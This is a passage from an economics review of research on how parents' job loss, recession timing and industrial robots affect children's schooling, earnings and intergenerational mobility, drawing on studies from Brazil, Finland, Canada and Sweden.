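Better-off families cut back on private schooling instead. Many send their children to private schools, whose pupils do better in the national university entrance exam. After a parent's job loss, children in private schools became up to 4.5 percentage points more likely to move to a public school, which is free.

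In household surveys, children aged 14 to 17 were more likely to take informal jobs after a parent lost a formal one. About 13% of Brazilians that age work, and 39% of dropouts give the need to work as their main reason for leaving school. The increase in work did not last long, but a few months of missed lessons could make a pupil fail the year or leave for good.

The probability that a teenage boy entered a school inside a juvenile correctional facility rose by 33% by the end of the layoff year. Such entries are very rare, so the increase amounts to about two extra boys in every 10,000, and in some of the researchers' alternative calculations it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The records do not include the boys' offences, but it is a reasonable guess that they were trying to replace lost income, since three-quarters of prosecutions of 18-year-olds are for economic crimes.

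The evidence on teenage pregnancy is firmer. Among girls aged 11 to 15 before a parent's layoff, the chance of having a child rose by 18%, or about one more girl in every 1,000. Britto and colleagues see this as a possible sign of distress at home. Poorer couples were no more likely to separate, perhaps because they could not afford rent on two homes.

### Missing the benefit by a few days

Brazilian unemployment benefit replaces about 80% of previous pay, on average, for three to five months. Workers qualify after six months in a job, but can claim again only if at least sixteen months separate the two layoffs. For example, a parent who claimed benefits after a layoff on 10 January 2011, found new work and was laid off again on 5 May 2012 would get nothing, because the sixteen months end on 10 May. A parent with the same history whose second layoff came on 15 May would get several months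 of payments.

Few families fall within days of the cut-off, so the researchers included everyone up to 60 days on either side. They then had to allow for the possibility that parents with longer gaps between layoffs differ from those with shorter ones. They did this with a regression discontinuity, which in simplified form is:

child enrolled = a + b × eligible + c × days + d × (eligible × days) + everything else

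Here "days" is the number of days past the cut-off, negative for parents who fell short, and "eligible" is 1 for parents who reached it and 0 for the rest. The equation fits one straight line to the ineligible families and another to the eligible ones. At the cut-off, "days" is zero, so the lines have heights a and a + b. The gap between them, b, is the effect of qualifying for the benefit.

The sample covers parents on the welfare register who lost a second job between 2009 and 2014 and were outside the top quarter of incomes. Parents just past the cut-off were 64 percentage points more likely to draw benefits and received 2.7 more months of payments on average. The table shows their children's outcomes over the next three years, with 95% ranges calculated from the published margins of error.

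| Outcome | Just short of the cut-off | Effect of qualifying | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In school, grades for ages 13–17 | 86% | +1.4 points | +0.2 to +2.6 |
| In school, grades for ages 6–12 | 96% | −0.2 points | −0.8 to +0.4 |
| Behind for age, grades for ages 13–17 | 32% | −1.3 points | −3.1 to +0.5 |
| Behind for age, grades for ages 6–12 | 26% | +0.1 points | −1.3 to +1.5 |

Unemployment benefits kept more teenagers in school. Not every eligible parent claimed them, so the gain for families who drew benefits because they qualified would be larger, about 2.2 points (1.4 divided by 0.64). Nearly all younger children were in school anyway, so there was little room for enrollment to rise. The results for falling behind are too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

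Sons of parents eligible for unemployment benefits were 49% less likely to enter a correctional facility, but the margin of error runs from a 5% to a 93% reduction. Among children who started in private schools, those with eligible parents ended up in schools with better-off pupils, though they were not clearly more likely to stay in the private system. There was no clear effect on teenage pregnancy. A research summary in VoxDev's *Unemployment insurance* reports that benefits also did not curb the rise in domestic violence after job loss.

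The comparison would be misleading if some parents could arrange to lose their jobs just after the cut-off. Another Brazilian study, listed by VoxDev, found that firms and workers arranged layoffs strategically once the worker was eligible for benefits. But Britto and colleagues found no cluster of layoffs just past sixteen months, and families on the two sides of the cut-off had similar characteristics and school records beforehand.

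They estimate from the data that 7% of layoff dates were manipulated. With that share, the true effect on teenagers' enrolment could be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.4 percentage points, and the margin of error around that range extends slightly below zero. The finding is therefore reasonably secure if parents did not time their layoffs, but less so if a few did.

### Is it the money?

Families on both sides of the cut-off had just been through a parent's job loss, and they differed in whether they received a few months of unemployment benefits. Comparing them gives better evidence that lost income harms children than comparing rich and poor families does.

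Benefits may also have given parents more time to keep their children in school. Eligible parents stayed out of formal work about 11 weeks longer, from a base of 47 weeks. The effect on enrolment stayed at 1.4 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for the length of unemployment. This is some evidence that the extra time does not explain the effect, but it is not conclusive, because the benefit itself affects how long people stay unemployed, and adjusting for a consequence of the benefit can introduce bias.

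It is harder to explain why such small payments had such a large effect on schooling. Among the families in the benefits comparison, a parent's job loss lowered enrolment by 1.8 percentage points over three years, and qualifying for benefits offset more than three-quarters of that drop. The extra payments came to about 1,800 reais, while the parents lost about 5,200 reais a year in earnings, so the benefit replaced about 12% of the loss over three years. If children's schooling depended on the family's total income over their childhood, as in the standard theory, replacing 12% of the lost earnings should offset only about 12% of the drop in enrolment.

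Britto and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the payments arrive in the first six months, when families need them most. If they are right, job loss harms teenagers' schooling mainly because families run out of cash, and a short payment at the right moment could do far more good than its size suggests. However, the estimate is imprecise. At the bottom of its range, 0.2 points, benefits would have offset only about a tenth of the harm, as the standard theory predicts.

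The parents in this comparison had also lost two jobs in less than two years. Severance pay in Brazil is about 1.3 months' earnings for each year in the job, so they had little money to fall back on. Unemployment benefits would probably help children less if their parent was dismissed after ten years, with more than a year's pay in severance.

Cash may also help children partly by reducing stress at home, but this design can't separate that effect from the effect of what the money buys. A few months of benefits may not address all the harm from job loss. In *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (2024), Britto, Sampaio and two co-authors found that mass layoffs in Brazil raised men's hospital admissions by 33% and their risk of death by 23%, and that their children suffered too.

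The extra schooling would also offset part of what unemployment benefits cost the state. Economists usually weigh the help benefits give against the cost of people staying out of work longer. An earlier study put that cost in Brazil at about 22 centavos for every real paid out. Britto and colleagues estimate that the extra schooling would eventually return about 14 centavos per real in taxes on the children's higher earnings, assuming 35 years of work, a 5% interest rate and the 12% rise in earnings from each year of school.

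### What the records leave out

The children were too young for the researchers to see their adult earnings. It is also unclear how much they gained from the extra enrolment, since a teenager who stays enrolled for another year may not learn much. Britto and colleagues' study was under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies* in July 2025, according to Britto's CV, and a research catalogue still listed only working-paper versions in June 2026.

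The larger gap concerns informal workers, who made up about 45% of Brazil's workforce in these years and don't qualify for unemployment benefits. The study can't show what happens to children when these parents lose work, though the pattern by income suggests the effects would be worse.

### Other poorer countries

Other studies also link parents' job loss to less schooling, though much of this evidence is weaker. *Youth Responses to Parental Unemployment in a Context of High Informality* (Claudino, 2025) reviews the few that exist. In the Palestinian territories, Di Maio and Nisticò found that a parent's job loss raised the chance that a child aged 10 to 16 would drop out by 9 percentage points, far more than in Brazil. In Mexico during the peso crisis of the 1990s, girls whose parents lost work were less likely to attend school. An older Brazilian study linked fathers' job losses during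 economic crises to children dropping out. The Mexican and older Brazilian findings are correlations, so they may partly reflect other differences between parents who lose their jobs and those who don't.

ZEW's *Parents’ Job Loss Lowers Children’s Educational Opportunities* describes a study of 19,000 Argentine households between 1995 and 2015 that also linked job loss to children dropping out of school. When an Argentine man lost his job, his partner became 15 percentage points more likely to enter the labour market, whereas in Brazil the other parent's earnings did not rise. The Brazilian figures cover only formal jobs, so they may miss mothers who took informal work.

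Helter Claudino's master's dissertation uses a Brazilian household survey that records informal jobs to follow young people aged 14 to 24 for a year after one parent became unemployed while the other kept working. The share working or looking for work rose by 10 percentage points, from 42%. Employment rose by less, because some looked for jobs and didn't find any. Those under 21 mostly went into informal jobs, while those aged 21 to 24 were more likely to find formal ones. Almost all the response came from young people who had been outside the labour market, and it was strongest in the poorest families.

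College attendance among 18- to 24-year-olds fell by about 5% after a parent lost a job. The drop was mainly at private universities, which charge fees. Attendance at public universities, which are free, dipped at first and then recovered. This suggests that fees matter when a parent loses a job, although the sample of students is small and those at private universities may differ in other ways. Hilger found much smaller effects in the United States, where poorer students can get more aid. Brazil had no large national cash programme for people of this age until it introduced Pé-de-Meia in 2024, so the families studied had less help than they would have now.

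## Young Finnish workers who lost jobs, and the help their parents could give

Parents can also affect how well their adult children cope with losing a job. Kaila, Nix and Riukula (2025), in *Impact of an Early-Career Shock on Intergenerational Mobility*, followed Finns aged 25 to 35 whose workplaces closed. Workers whose parents were in the bottom fifth of earnings lost 154% more pay than those whose parents were in the top fifth, and a closure put about twice as many of them out of work. A gap like this would help keep the children of poor parents poor even if the parents never lost a job.

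### Comparing rich and poor children after a closure

Finnish registers link workers to their employers and to both biological parents. The researchers averaged the parents' combined earnings from 1988 until the child lost the job, and ranked the parents against those of other children born in the same year. They counted a workplace as closed if it vanished from the registers between 1993 and 2010, unless at least 70% of its staff reappeared together at one new workplace. They also included people who left in the year before a closure, if the workplace was cutting more than 30% of its staff.

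All the workers had held their jobs for at least three years before losing them. Goodman-Bacon and McKay (2022) point out in *The long coattails of economic inequality* that the vast majority of those from the poorest families had already risen into the top 60% of earners. The question was whether they could keep these gains.

The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare 2,870 displaced workers from the bottom fifth of families, and 3,755 from the top fifth, with other workers from the same fifth.

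| Change caused by the closure | Parents in bottom fifth | Parents in top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Employment after one year | −17.4 points | −8.5 points |
| Employment after six years | −3.6 points | −1.2 points |
| Earnings after two years | −15.5% | −5.9% |
| Earnings after six years | −4.0% | −2.2% |
| Total earnings lost in six years | €18,254 | €7,193 |
| The same, in years of previous pay | 0.67 | 0.23 |

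The gap in earnings was statistically significant for the first three years, and the gap in employment was still significant after six. Finnish unemployment benefit replaces about 60% of pay for 300 to 500 days. Counting benefits as income made both groups' losses smaller, but the gap remained. Average income over the six years was down 5.2% for the bottom group and 1.9% for the top group.

The evidence for a gap in employment is stronger than the evidence for a gap in earnings. In the main estimates, earnings fell by an average of 8.1% for the bottom group and 3.1% for the top. With a matched comparison, the falls were 9.8% and 6.8%, and that 3-point gap is within the margin of error. The employment gap grew slightly under the same method.

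### Why the gap exists

At workplaces that employed people from both groups, a closure lowered employment by 7.7 percentage points for the bottom group and 3.4 points for the top, and lowered earnings by 8.8% and 1.5%, respectively. The results therefore do not arise simply because children of poorer parents work for weaker firms.

Differences in the workers' own earnings don't explain the gap either. Kaila and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by what they earned before the closure, and in every fifth, those with the richest parents fell the least in the earnings ranking. Among workers in the top fifth, those with the poorest parents dropped 4.7 places and those with the richest dropped 2.1.

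Education explains more of the gap. About half of the displaced workers from the top group had tertiary education, compared with 29% of those from the bottom group, and workers with tertiary education lost only a third to a half as much as those with basic schooling. The researchers calculated that if both groups had the same mix of education, the gap would shrink by 78% for earnings but only 22% for employment. They acknowledge that their method may slightly overstate education's role.

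To measure direct help from parents, they then listed every firm where each worker's father had worked since 1988 and checked whether the child joined one of them after the closure. Among people who had not been working with their fathers, the chance of doing so rose in the first year by 0.5 percentage points for the top group and by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, for the bottom group. Even if none of these people would otherwise have found work, jobs at fathers' firms account for only about 4% of the employment gap. The measure leaves out mothers' employers and contacts through siblings, other relatives and school friends, so the full effect of connections could be larger.

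Connections may matter more for getting a good job in the first place. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers* (Staiger, 2025) found that 29% of people in the United States work for a parent's employer at least once by age 30. Doing so raises their initial earnings by 24%, mainly by getting them into higher-paying firms, and is more common among children of high earners.

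Parents can also offer a place to live. Goodman-Bacon and McKay describe research finding that living near one's parents greatly reduced the harm from job loss, and other work on unemployed people who move back home. In Finland, however, losing a job made neither group noticeably more likely to live with their parents.

About three-quarters of the employment gap remains unexplained if schooling and fathers' firms account for separate parts of it. Money from parents is an obvious possible explanation, but it could either shorten or lengthen a worker's time without a job. The Finns with richer parents went back to work sooner, although a financial cushion could have let them wait longer for a better job.

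Family connections fit that pattern better, and the timing of the closures also supports this explanation. When the economy was growing, the fall in employment was three times as large for the bottom group as for the top. In recessions both groups lost more, but the fall was only 1.4 times as large for the bottom group. Kaila and colleagues suggest that family connections are less useful when few firms are hiring.

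Parents' money or contacts might also help displaced workers move quickly to a new industry, occupation or region. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that the displaced West Germans who lost little had made such moves quickly, especially to new regions. Such help could partly explain why colleagues from rich and poor families fared so differently after losing jobs at the same workplace.

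### A different result in the United States

The Chicago Fed study of displaced Americans found "strikingly similar" losses among workers with high-income and low-income parents. This is surprising because Finland has more generous benefits and more mobility than the United States, where Goodman-Bacon and McKay expected family background to matter more.

The results of the two studies may differ for two reasons. The American sample included workers up to the age of 55, and parents probably help a 28-year-old more than a 50-year-old. Education also protected people in Finland, while American graduates lost a larger share of their pay than other workers. Children of rich parents are more likely to have degrees, so graduates' larger losses may have cancelled out any help from their families in the American study. It will remain unclear how far the Finnish results apply to other countries until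 someone repeats the comparison there with equally good records.

### What this does to mobility

Kaila and colleagues also estimated how closures change the rank–rank slope. Leaving out small differences that existed beforehand, their result for the six years after a closure is:

child's rank = constant + 0.110 × parents' rank − 5.8 × displaced + 0.033 × (parents' rank × displaced)

Among young Finnish workers who kept clear of plant closures, each extra place in their parents' ranking went with 0.110 of a place in their own earnings ranking. Among those who lost their jobs in a closure, this slope was 0.143, or 30% higher. A closure lowered a worker's earnings rank by about 5.4 places if their parents were at the 10th percentile and by about 2.8 if their parents were at the 90th. The increase in the slope peaked at about 0.06 in the second year after the closure and had fallen to 0.02 by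 the sixth.

These slopes are low because the sample contains only people with steady jobs. For the Finnish population as a whole, the slope is 0.191. To estimate how much job loss contributes to this slope, the researchers simulated careers from age 30 to 40, starting from people's real earnings. Each year, people became unemployed at the rates seen in the data, from 3.5% for children of the richest tenth of parents to 6% for children of the poorest tenth. For six years, those who became unemployed had the earnings losses typical of their family background.

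By age 40, the simulated slope was 0.2001, 3.7% higher than the 0.1930 in a simulation without job loss. This difference widens the expected gap between people with parents at the 10th and 90th percentiles by just over half a percentile. About 70% of the increase came from people from poorer families losing more when they lost a job, and the rest from their higher risk of losing one.

This may be an underestimate, because the simulation assumes that everyone recovers fully after six years. But it could also be too high, because the simulation applies income losses measured after closures to everyone who becomes unemployed, including people who quit. A second method, based on people's actual incomes in their thirties, gave an increase of 6% in the slope and 19% in the intergenerational elasticity. By any of the rank-based estimates, job loss in early adulthood accounts for a small part of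 the link between parents' and children's incomes, though a considerable one for an event that happens to so few people each year.

### Starting work in a recession

Young people can also lose out without losing a job, if few firms are hiring when they finish their education. A bad start can lead to a lasting loss of earnings or employment, which economists call scarring. This is one reason to care whether generative AI reduces entry-level hiring.

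*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked the university records of Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995 to their later tax records. The study compared men who graduated under different youth unemployment rates, either in the same province in different years or in different provinces in the same year.

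A typical recession, which raised youth unemployment by 5 points, lowered graduates' earnings by about 9% in the first year. The loss was about 4% after five years and 2% after nine, and it had disappeared by the tenth. Over the decade, graduates lost about 5% of what they would have earned. A similar rise in unemployment two or three years into a career did much less harm.

Most of the lasting loss came from lower weekly pay. Graduates who started in a recession joined smaller firms that paid less, and the lower quality of their employers accounts for up to 40–50% of the lasting loss. They recovered partly by moving to better firms and partly through raises at the firms they were already in.

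How quickly the men recovered depended on what and where they had studied. The researchers used each man's university, subject and length of study to predict his earnings. In the top fifth of predicted earnings, a recession reduced earnings by about 7.5% in the first year but by less than 2% after four years, because these men moved quickly to better firms. In the bottom fifth, the initial loss was about 15%, and half of it remained after ten years. Oreopoulos and his co-authors explain this with a model in which changing jobs gets harder with age, as people marry and buy homes. In the model, people who get fewer offers settle down before they can get back to a good employer.

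Some new workers lose more than graduates do. In a review of this research, von Wachter (2020) put the typical initial loss for all new workers at 10–15%. Losses were somewhat larger for people who left education after high school and particularly large for nonwhite workers. Employment may suffer for longer than in the older Canadian data, where the effect faded within three years. Econofact reports that employment losses were worse and more persistent for US graduates who entered work around the Great Recession.

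### Does a recession hurt graduates from poor families more?

Astinova (2025), in *Initial Labor Market Conditions*, grouped graduates by their parents' income, which the Canadian researchers had not done. The paper used newer Canadian tax records covering about 200,000 people who finished post-secondary education from 2006 onwards. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year they graduated, those from the poorest fifth of families earned about $2,300 a year less over the first three years, in 2002 Canadian dollars, while the others earned about $1,500 a year less. After that, the two groups' losses were similar.

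The gap between the groups is more reliable than the size of the losses. Astinova relies on the national unemployment rate, and the period she studies contains only one major recession followed by enough years of data to study. Anything else unusual about the people who graduated then could distort the estimated loss. But both groups graduated in the same years, so this affects the comparison between them much less. The gap also remained when she compared graduates with the same type of degree and field of study.

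Astinova suggests that parents' money lets graduates hold out for a better job, while graduates without it must take whatever they can get. New graduates in Canada usually haven't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefits, so their families are their main safety net. In her model of the labour market, removing unemployment benefits lowers everyone's wages, and lowers them most for people with few savings.

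Her explanation seems to contradict the Finnish evidence that workers from poor families took longer to find a job, but both could be right. Displaced Finns had benefits to live on, so they were under less pressure to accept the first offer, and contacts may have mattered more than cash. If so, unemployment benefits for new graduates might narrow the gap in Canada but would do little about the one in Finland.

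Some of the lasting damage from recessions may instead reflect who goes to college. High unemployment pushes some people who would otherwise have looked for work into college, and Pavlova (2026), in *Graduates in a Cycle*, finds that they tend to have lower test scores and less-educated mothers. She used survey data on Americans who graduated between 1976 and 2019, and separated those who enrolled when unemployment was low from those who enrolled when it was high.

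Each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowered initial earnings by 1.7% for graduates who had enrolled in good times, and the loss faded within three years. For those who had enrolled in bad times, the loss was 2.8% and lasted more than a decade. Graduates whose mothers had little education also lost significantly more than others. If the same was true in Canada, the ten-year average there may combine a short setback for most graduates with a long one for a smaller group, many of them from poorer families.

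A bad start can also push people into more education, and some of them end up better off. In *Graduating in a recession and family formation*, Blomster and Lombardi studied Finns who finished their education between 1989 and 1999, when unemployment passed 30% in some areas. Men with secondary schooling who entered the worst local job markets often went back to study. Their earnings recovered within about five years and then exceeded those of men who had finished in better times. Women with the same schooling were less likely to return to study and had no lasting gain, while men and women with tertiary education lost income over the long run. The study did not compare people by their parents' income, so it is not clear whether men from poor families were as able to return to study as other men.

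## Robots in Swedish industry in the 1990s

A machine can take over part of a trade without any firm closing. Some workers lose their jobs, while others keep them but get smaller pay rises or move to worse work. Registers don't record whether a robot caused these losses, so they are hard to trace. *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (Heyman and Olsson, 2022) instead compares Swedish parents who did similar work in industries that installed many robots and in industries that installed few. The December 2025 version follows their children's earnings until 2019. Children of low-paid parents in the robot-heavy industries did somewhat worse as adults, but children of well-paid parents did not.

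Heyman and Olsson started with 565,297 parents who in 1990 had a job, earned at least 50,000 kronor a year (about $4,450) and had children aged 7 to 15. They ranked the parents by average earnings in 1985 and 1990, and the children by average earnings from 2015 to 2019. The parents were about 40 in 1990 and the children about 38 when their earnings were measured, so the study compares the two generations at nearly the same point in their careers.

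### Which parents were exposed

The first measure of exposure is how fast robots spread in the parent's industry. It is the increase in the number of robots in use from 1994 to 2004, divided by the industry's workforce in 1990. Industries above the median count as high-robot. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and include only reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes. Car manufacturing and rubber and plastics had the largest increases. Sweden as a whole went from about one robot per thousand workers in 1994 to nearly four in 2021.

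The second measure is how much of the parent's own work a robot could do. The economist Michael Webb scored American occupations by how much the wording of robot patents overlapped with written descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Heyman and Olsson applied his scores to 90 Swedish occupations and classed those in the upper half as exposed. Operators of construction equipment, industrial truck drivers and lift installers have some of the highest scores, while artists, priests and postal carriers have the lowest.

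Neither a parent's industry nor their occupation is enough alone to measure exposure to robots. An office manager at a car plant works among robots that cannot do her job, and a truck driver may work in a warehouse that never buys one. Occupation is particularly misleading because people in exposed jobs earn less and have less schooling to begin with. Their children ranked 3.6 places lower than other children even after adjustment for the parents' education and the kind of firm they worked for, but much of that gap may be unrelated to robots. The useful comparison is between parents in equally exposed occupations, some in industries that adopted robots and others in industries that did not.

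Before the robots came, parents in exposed occupations who worked in high-robot industries were already younger, earned less and had less education than those in low-robot industries, but they worked for larger firms with higher average pay. Heyman and Olsson therefore paired parents in high-robot industries with parents in low-robot industries who had the same sex, level of education and percentile of earnings, were in the same age band and business sector, and worked for firms of similar size and pay. The resulting 83,379 pairs include 96% of the parents in high-robot industries but leave out most of those in low-robot industries. Most of the remaining parents are manual workers, 72% are men, and only 5% went to university.

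Military records made it possible to check the matching. Most Swedish men of that generation took an ability test at enlistment, and scores were available for 62,329 of the fathers. Although the scores were not used in the matching, fathers in the two kinds of industry had done about equally well.

Matching also can't account for why an industry buys robots. It may do so because its sales are booming or because it is in trouble, and either could affect families directly. Heyman and Olsson therefore used an instrumental variable, the average spread of robots in the same industries in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. The spread of robots abroad should reflect machines getting cheaper and better everywhere, not events peculiar to Swedish firms.

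### A steeper slope, from a low base

For parents in exposed occupations, the main result without the instrument is:

child's rank = constant + 0.117 × parent's rank − 2.3 × robot industry + 0.030 × (parent's rank × robot industry)

The rank–rank slope was 0.117 for children whose parents worked in low-robot industries and 0.147 for those whose parents worked in high-robot industries, about 25% higher (95% range roughly 14% to 37%). Using the instrument raised the estimated difference from 0.030 to 0.036. For parents in less exposed occupations, the industry's robots made no difference to the slope.

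By this equation, a child whose parent was at the 10th percentile ranked about 2 places lower if the parent's industry adopted robots. The loss was about 0.8 of a place at the median and disappeared from around the 78th percentile upwards.

The slope was low even with the 25% increase. The expected gap between children of parents at the 10th and 90th percentiles was 9.4 places in low-robot industries and 11.8 in high-robot ones. Chetty and colleagues' slope for the United States implies a gap of 27 places. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the American one uses the whole family's income, while Heyman and Olsson paired each child with one parent at a time and counted only that parent's earnings. Earlier Swedish work on fathers and sons found a stronger link than Heyman and Olsson did. Still, the extra 2.4 places are far too few to bring exposed Swedish families to the American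 level.

The effect on the whole country must also have been small, because only about 12% of the original 565,297 parents worked in both an exposed occupation and a high-robot industry. If the slope rose by 0.03 for that group and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall slope would rise by only about 0.004.

Ahrsjö, Karadakic and Rasmussen (2023), in *Intergenerational Mobility Trends and the Changing Role of Female Labor*, found that incomes in Sweden, Denmark and Norway became more closely tied to parents' incomes for people born between 1951 and 1979. The link was stable between fathers and sons but strengthened between mothers and daughters, apparently because women's incomes came to reflect their abilities more closely. This trend is unlikely to explain the Swedish robot results, which are almost the same for sons and daughters and come from comparing parents of the same sex.

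### Children of low-paid parents

A steeper slope can mean that poor children do worse or that rich children do better, so Heyman and Olsson also looked at upward mobility, defined as the chance that a child whose parent was in the bottom quarter of earnings reached the top quarter. For parents in exposed occupations, working in a high-robot industry lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points from a base of 16.6%, or about one-seventh. The base comes from the constant in a regression with many other variables and has a wide margin of error, so the 2.4-point estimate is more reliable than the proportion.

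The table shows the effects on children of having a parent who worked in a high-robot industry, estimated with the instrument. The 95% ranges in brackets are calculated from the published margins of error.

| Children's outcome | Parent in an exposed occupation | Parent in a less exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the top quarter from the bottom | −2.4 points (−3.8 to −1.0) | +0.1 points (−1.9 to +2.1) |
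| Annual earnings | −1.8% (−2.8 to −0.8) | +0.7% (−0.6 to +2.0) |
| Unemployed at some time in 2015–19 | +0.5 points (−0.1 to +1.1) | −0.4 points (−1.0 to +0.2) |
| At least two years of university | −1.0 points (−2.2 to +0.2) | +1.6 points (+0.4 to +2.8) |

A loss of 1.8% of earnings is modest compared with the 8–9% that Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated for Canadian children whose fathers' firms closed. But all of those fathers had lost their jobs, while the Swedish average includes parents whose jobs robots did not affect. The gain in university attendance in the last column suggests that some families benefited from automation. When robots make a factory more productive, it may need more workers for the jobs robots can't do, and those workers' children may benefit.

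Among children of parents in exposed occupations, the average losses come from those whose parents were in the lower half of the earnings distribution. These children ranked about 2 places lower as adults if the parent's industry took up robots. They were also more likely to be unemployed, out of the labour force or receiving social benefits, had lower high-school grades and were less likely to go to university. Children of higher-earning parents in the same occupations and industries showed none of these effects. The study's only family outcome, whether the children lived alone as adults, did not change for either group.

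Heyman and Olsson describe the children who lost out as coming from low-income families, but they grouped families by one parent's earnings. A family with a low-paid mother and a well-paid father can therefore count as low-income. Women earned less than men, so the bottom group probably contains many more mothers than the top one. Carneiro and colleagues found in Norway that a mother's job loss harmed children more than a father's, so part of the difference between low and high earners could be due to whether the parent was a mother or a father. Heyman and Olsson report results separately for sons and daughters but not for mothers and fathers.

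Having two exposed parents may be much worse than having one. Among children with both parents in the matched sample, the extra slope linked to exposure was about four times as large, at 0.122. That estimate comes from only about 20,600 of the 233,504 parent–child pairs, and the true figure could be between 0.01 and 0.23.

### Lost income or an inherited trade?

The parents' own careers follow the same pattern as their children's. Heyman and Olsson tracked the parents in exposed occupations from 1991 to 2004. Low-paid parents in high-robot industries had smaller increases in earnings than similar parents elsewhere and were more likely to leave the labour force, claim social benefits and take sick leave. The best-paid quarter of parents gained if their industry took up robots. Registered unemployment did not differ between high-robot and other industries at any level of pay, so data on layoffs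 alone would not show most of the harm.

Other Swedish evidence also shows the largest losses among the lowest paid. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied people whose 1985 occupations later shrank sharply, mostly because of new technology. By 2013 these workers had earned 2–5% less in total than similar workers in other occupations. The lowest-paid third of each declining occupation lost 8–11%. Most workers coped by moving to other jobs, but the lowest paid had more trouble finding good ones.

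Heyman and Olsson conclude that financial strain is probably the main way automation affected the children, but the amounts of money involved seem too small to explain the whole effect. Lefgren and colleagues attributed about a third of the Swedish link between fathers' and sons' incomes to money, which implies that an 11% loss for the parent would lower the child's earnings by about 1%. Children of parents in the lower half of the distribution lost about 2 places in the ranking, which is roughly 4% of earnings, based on the average results, where a loss of 0.8 of a place went with a 1.8% loss of earnings. This comparison combines figures from different studies and could easily be off by half, but it leaves plenty of room for other causes, such as a parent's illness or the strain of being out of work.

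*Parental job loss and child human capital in the short and long run* (2019) raises a stronger objection. It covers more than 140,000 children whose parents lost jobs in Swedish workplace closures, and reports no effect on the children's health, school performance or outcomes as young adults. In a later version, Eva Mörk and her co-authors found that the parents' health, careers and relationships suffered but that the family's disposable income fell little. They think that generous unemployment insurance and the second parent's pay protected the children. If a closure barely reduces a Swedish family's disposable income, a gradual loss of earnings to robots should not reduce it much either. Heyman and Olsson measured the parents' earnings and which benefits they received, but not the household's disposable income.

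Both studies could still be right. An average over all closures can hide harm to the lowest paid, and the average harm from robots is also slight. The two shocks differ too. A machinist whose firm closes can look for the same work at a nearby firm, but that is harder when robots are spreading through the whole industry. A closure has a clear date and comes with a redundancy payment or benefit claim, while a worker whose pay stops growing may get no help.

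Children might also lose out by following their parents into a trade that robots are shrinking. Some evidence supports this. Among children whose parents were in exposed occupations, about 38% worked in exposed occupations themselves, and the share was 1.9 percentage points higher if the parent's industry adopted robots. Children were also more likely to work in a high-robot industry if their parents had.

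Inheriting a parent's trade doesn't explain the pattern of harm very well. The tendency to enter a high-robot industry was about as strong among children of high earners, who suffered no losses, as among children of low earners. Heyman and Olsson also compared children who had moved to less exposed occupations than their parents' with those who had not. For parents in exposed occupations, robots in the industry raised the slope by 0.048 among children who had moved and by a statistically insignificant 0.013 among those who had stayed. If inheriting a trade were the problem, the harm should have been greater among those who stayed.

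The split between children who stayed in their parents' line of work and those who left is weaker evidence than it looks. The two groups add up to the whole sample, so children with no recorded occupation presumably count as having left, which would put many of the jobless in the group that seems worst affected. Among the children who stayed in exposed work, those with the lowest-paid parents still ranked about one place lower if the parent's industry had taken up robots. The robots' effect on the family may also influence which occupation a child ends up in, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

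Better evidence on inherited trades comes from Sweden's recession of the early 1990s. *How Early Career Choices Adjust to Economic Crises* (Grenet, Grönqvist and colleagues, 2025) followed 176,000 students whose fathers lost jobs between 1991 and 1995, around the time the students chose a high-school programme. Swedish students make that choice at about 16, rarely change it, and often learn a trade in the programme. The study compared students whose fathers lost jobs in manufacturing or construction, the industries the recession hit hardest, just before the choice with those whose fathers lost such jobs just after it. It then subtracted the same difference among students whose fathers had lost jobs in other industries, to remove the general effect of a father losing his job when his child was younger.

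Students whose fathers lost their jobs before the students chose a high school programme were 11% less likely to complete one leading to the hard-hit industries. They were no less likely to finish high school, and early in their careers they earned 2–3% more and were 1.2% more likely to have a job. The effect was strongest at the start of the recession and in places where the recession was mild. In the worst-hit towns it was small and statistically insignificant, presumably because everybody there already knew which industries were in trouble. Grenet and colleagues conclude that students learned from their father's job loss which trades to avoid.

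Following a father into a declining trade costs money, and a visible shock can stop children from doing it. Robots may affect families without such a shock. In Heyman and Olsson's study, parents exposed to robots were no more likely to be unemployed than others, and a teenager may not notice that a father's raises have got smaller. That could be why the children of exposed parents moved slightly towards exposed work, while the children of laid-off fathers moved away from it.

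The two channels call for different help. In *When Robots Enter the Workplace*, a summary for general readers, Heyman and Olsson recommend income support and retraining for parents, and tutoring and mentoring for their children, but they tested none of these measures. In Sweden, the case for helping children directly seems stronger than the case for helping parents, because the state already replaces much of a parent's lost income and the children's grades fell anyway.

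### Was it the robots?

Other technology, above all computers, arrived in the same years. Heyman and Olsson adjusted for each industry's spending on software and for how much of each occupation's work software could do. The slope for exposed occupations was 0.031 higher than for less exposed ones before the adjustment and 0.030 higher after it. Counting robots installed up to 2015 instead of 2004 raised the difference to 0.053.

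They also ran a placebo test, replacing each occupation's robot score with a score for how much of the work artificial intelligence could do. Modern AI did not exist in the 1990s, so a similar result would have meant that the method was picking up something other than the effect of robots. The extra slope was close to zero.

The placebo test shows only that the pattern is absent from one set of relatively well-off occupations. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be good ones, and children of parents in them ranked about 3.4 places higher than others. The test can't show whether the cause was robots or something else that hurt manual workers in the same industries. Replacing the robot score with low education tests this more directly. The extra slope was then 0.028, almost the same as before, but the margin of error was so wide that it could be zero. Heyman and Olsson take this to mean that education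 is too crude a measure, but the result is equally consistent with trouble for less-educated workers in general.

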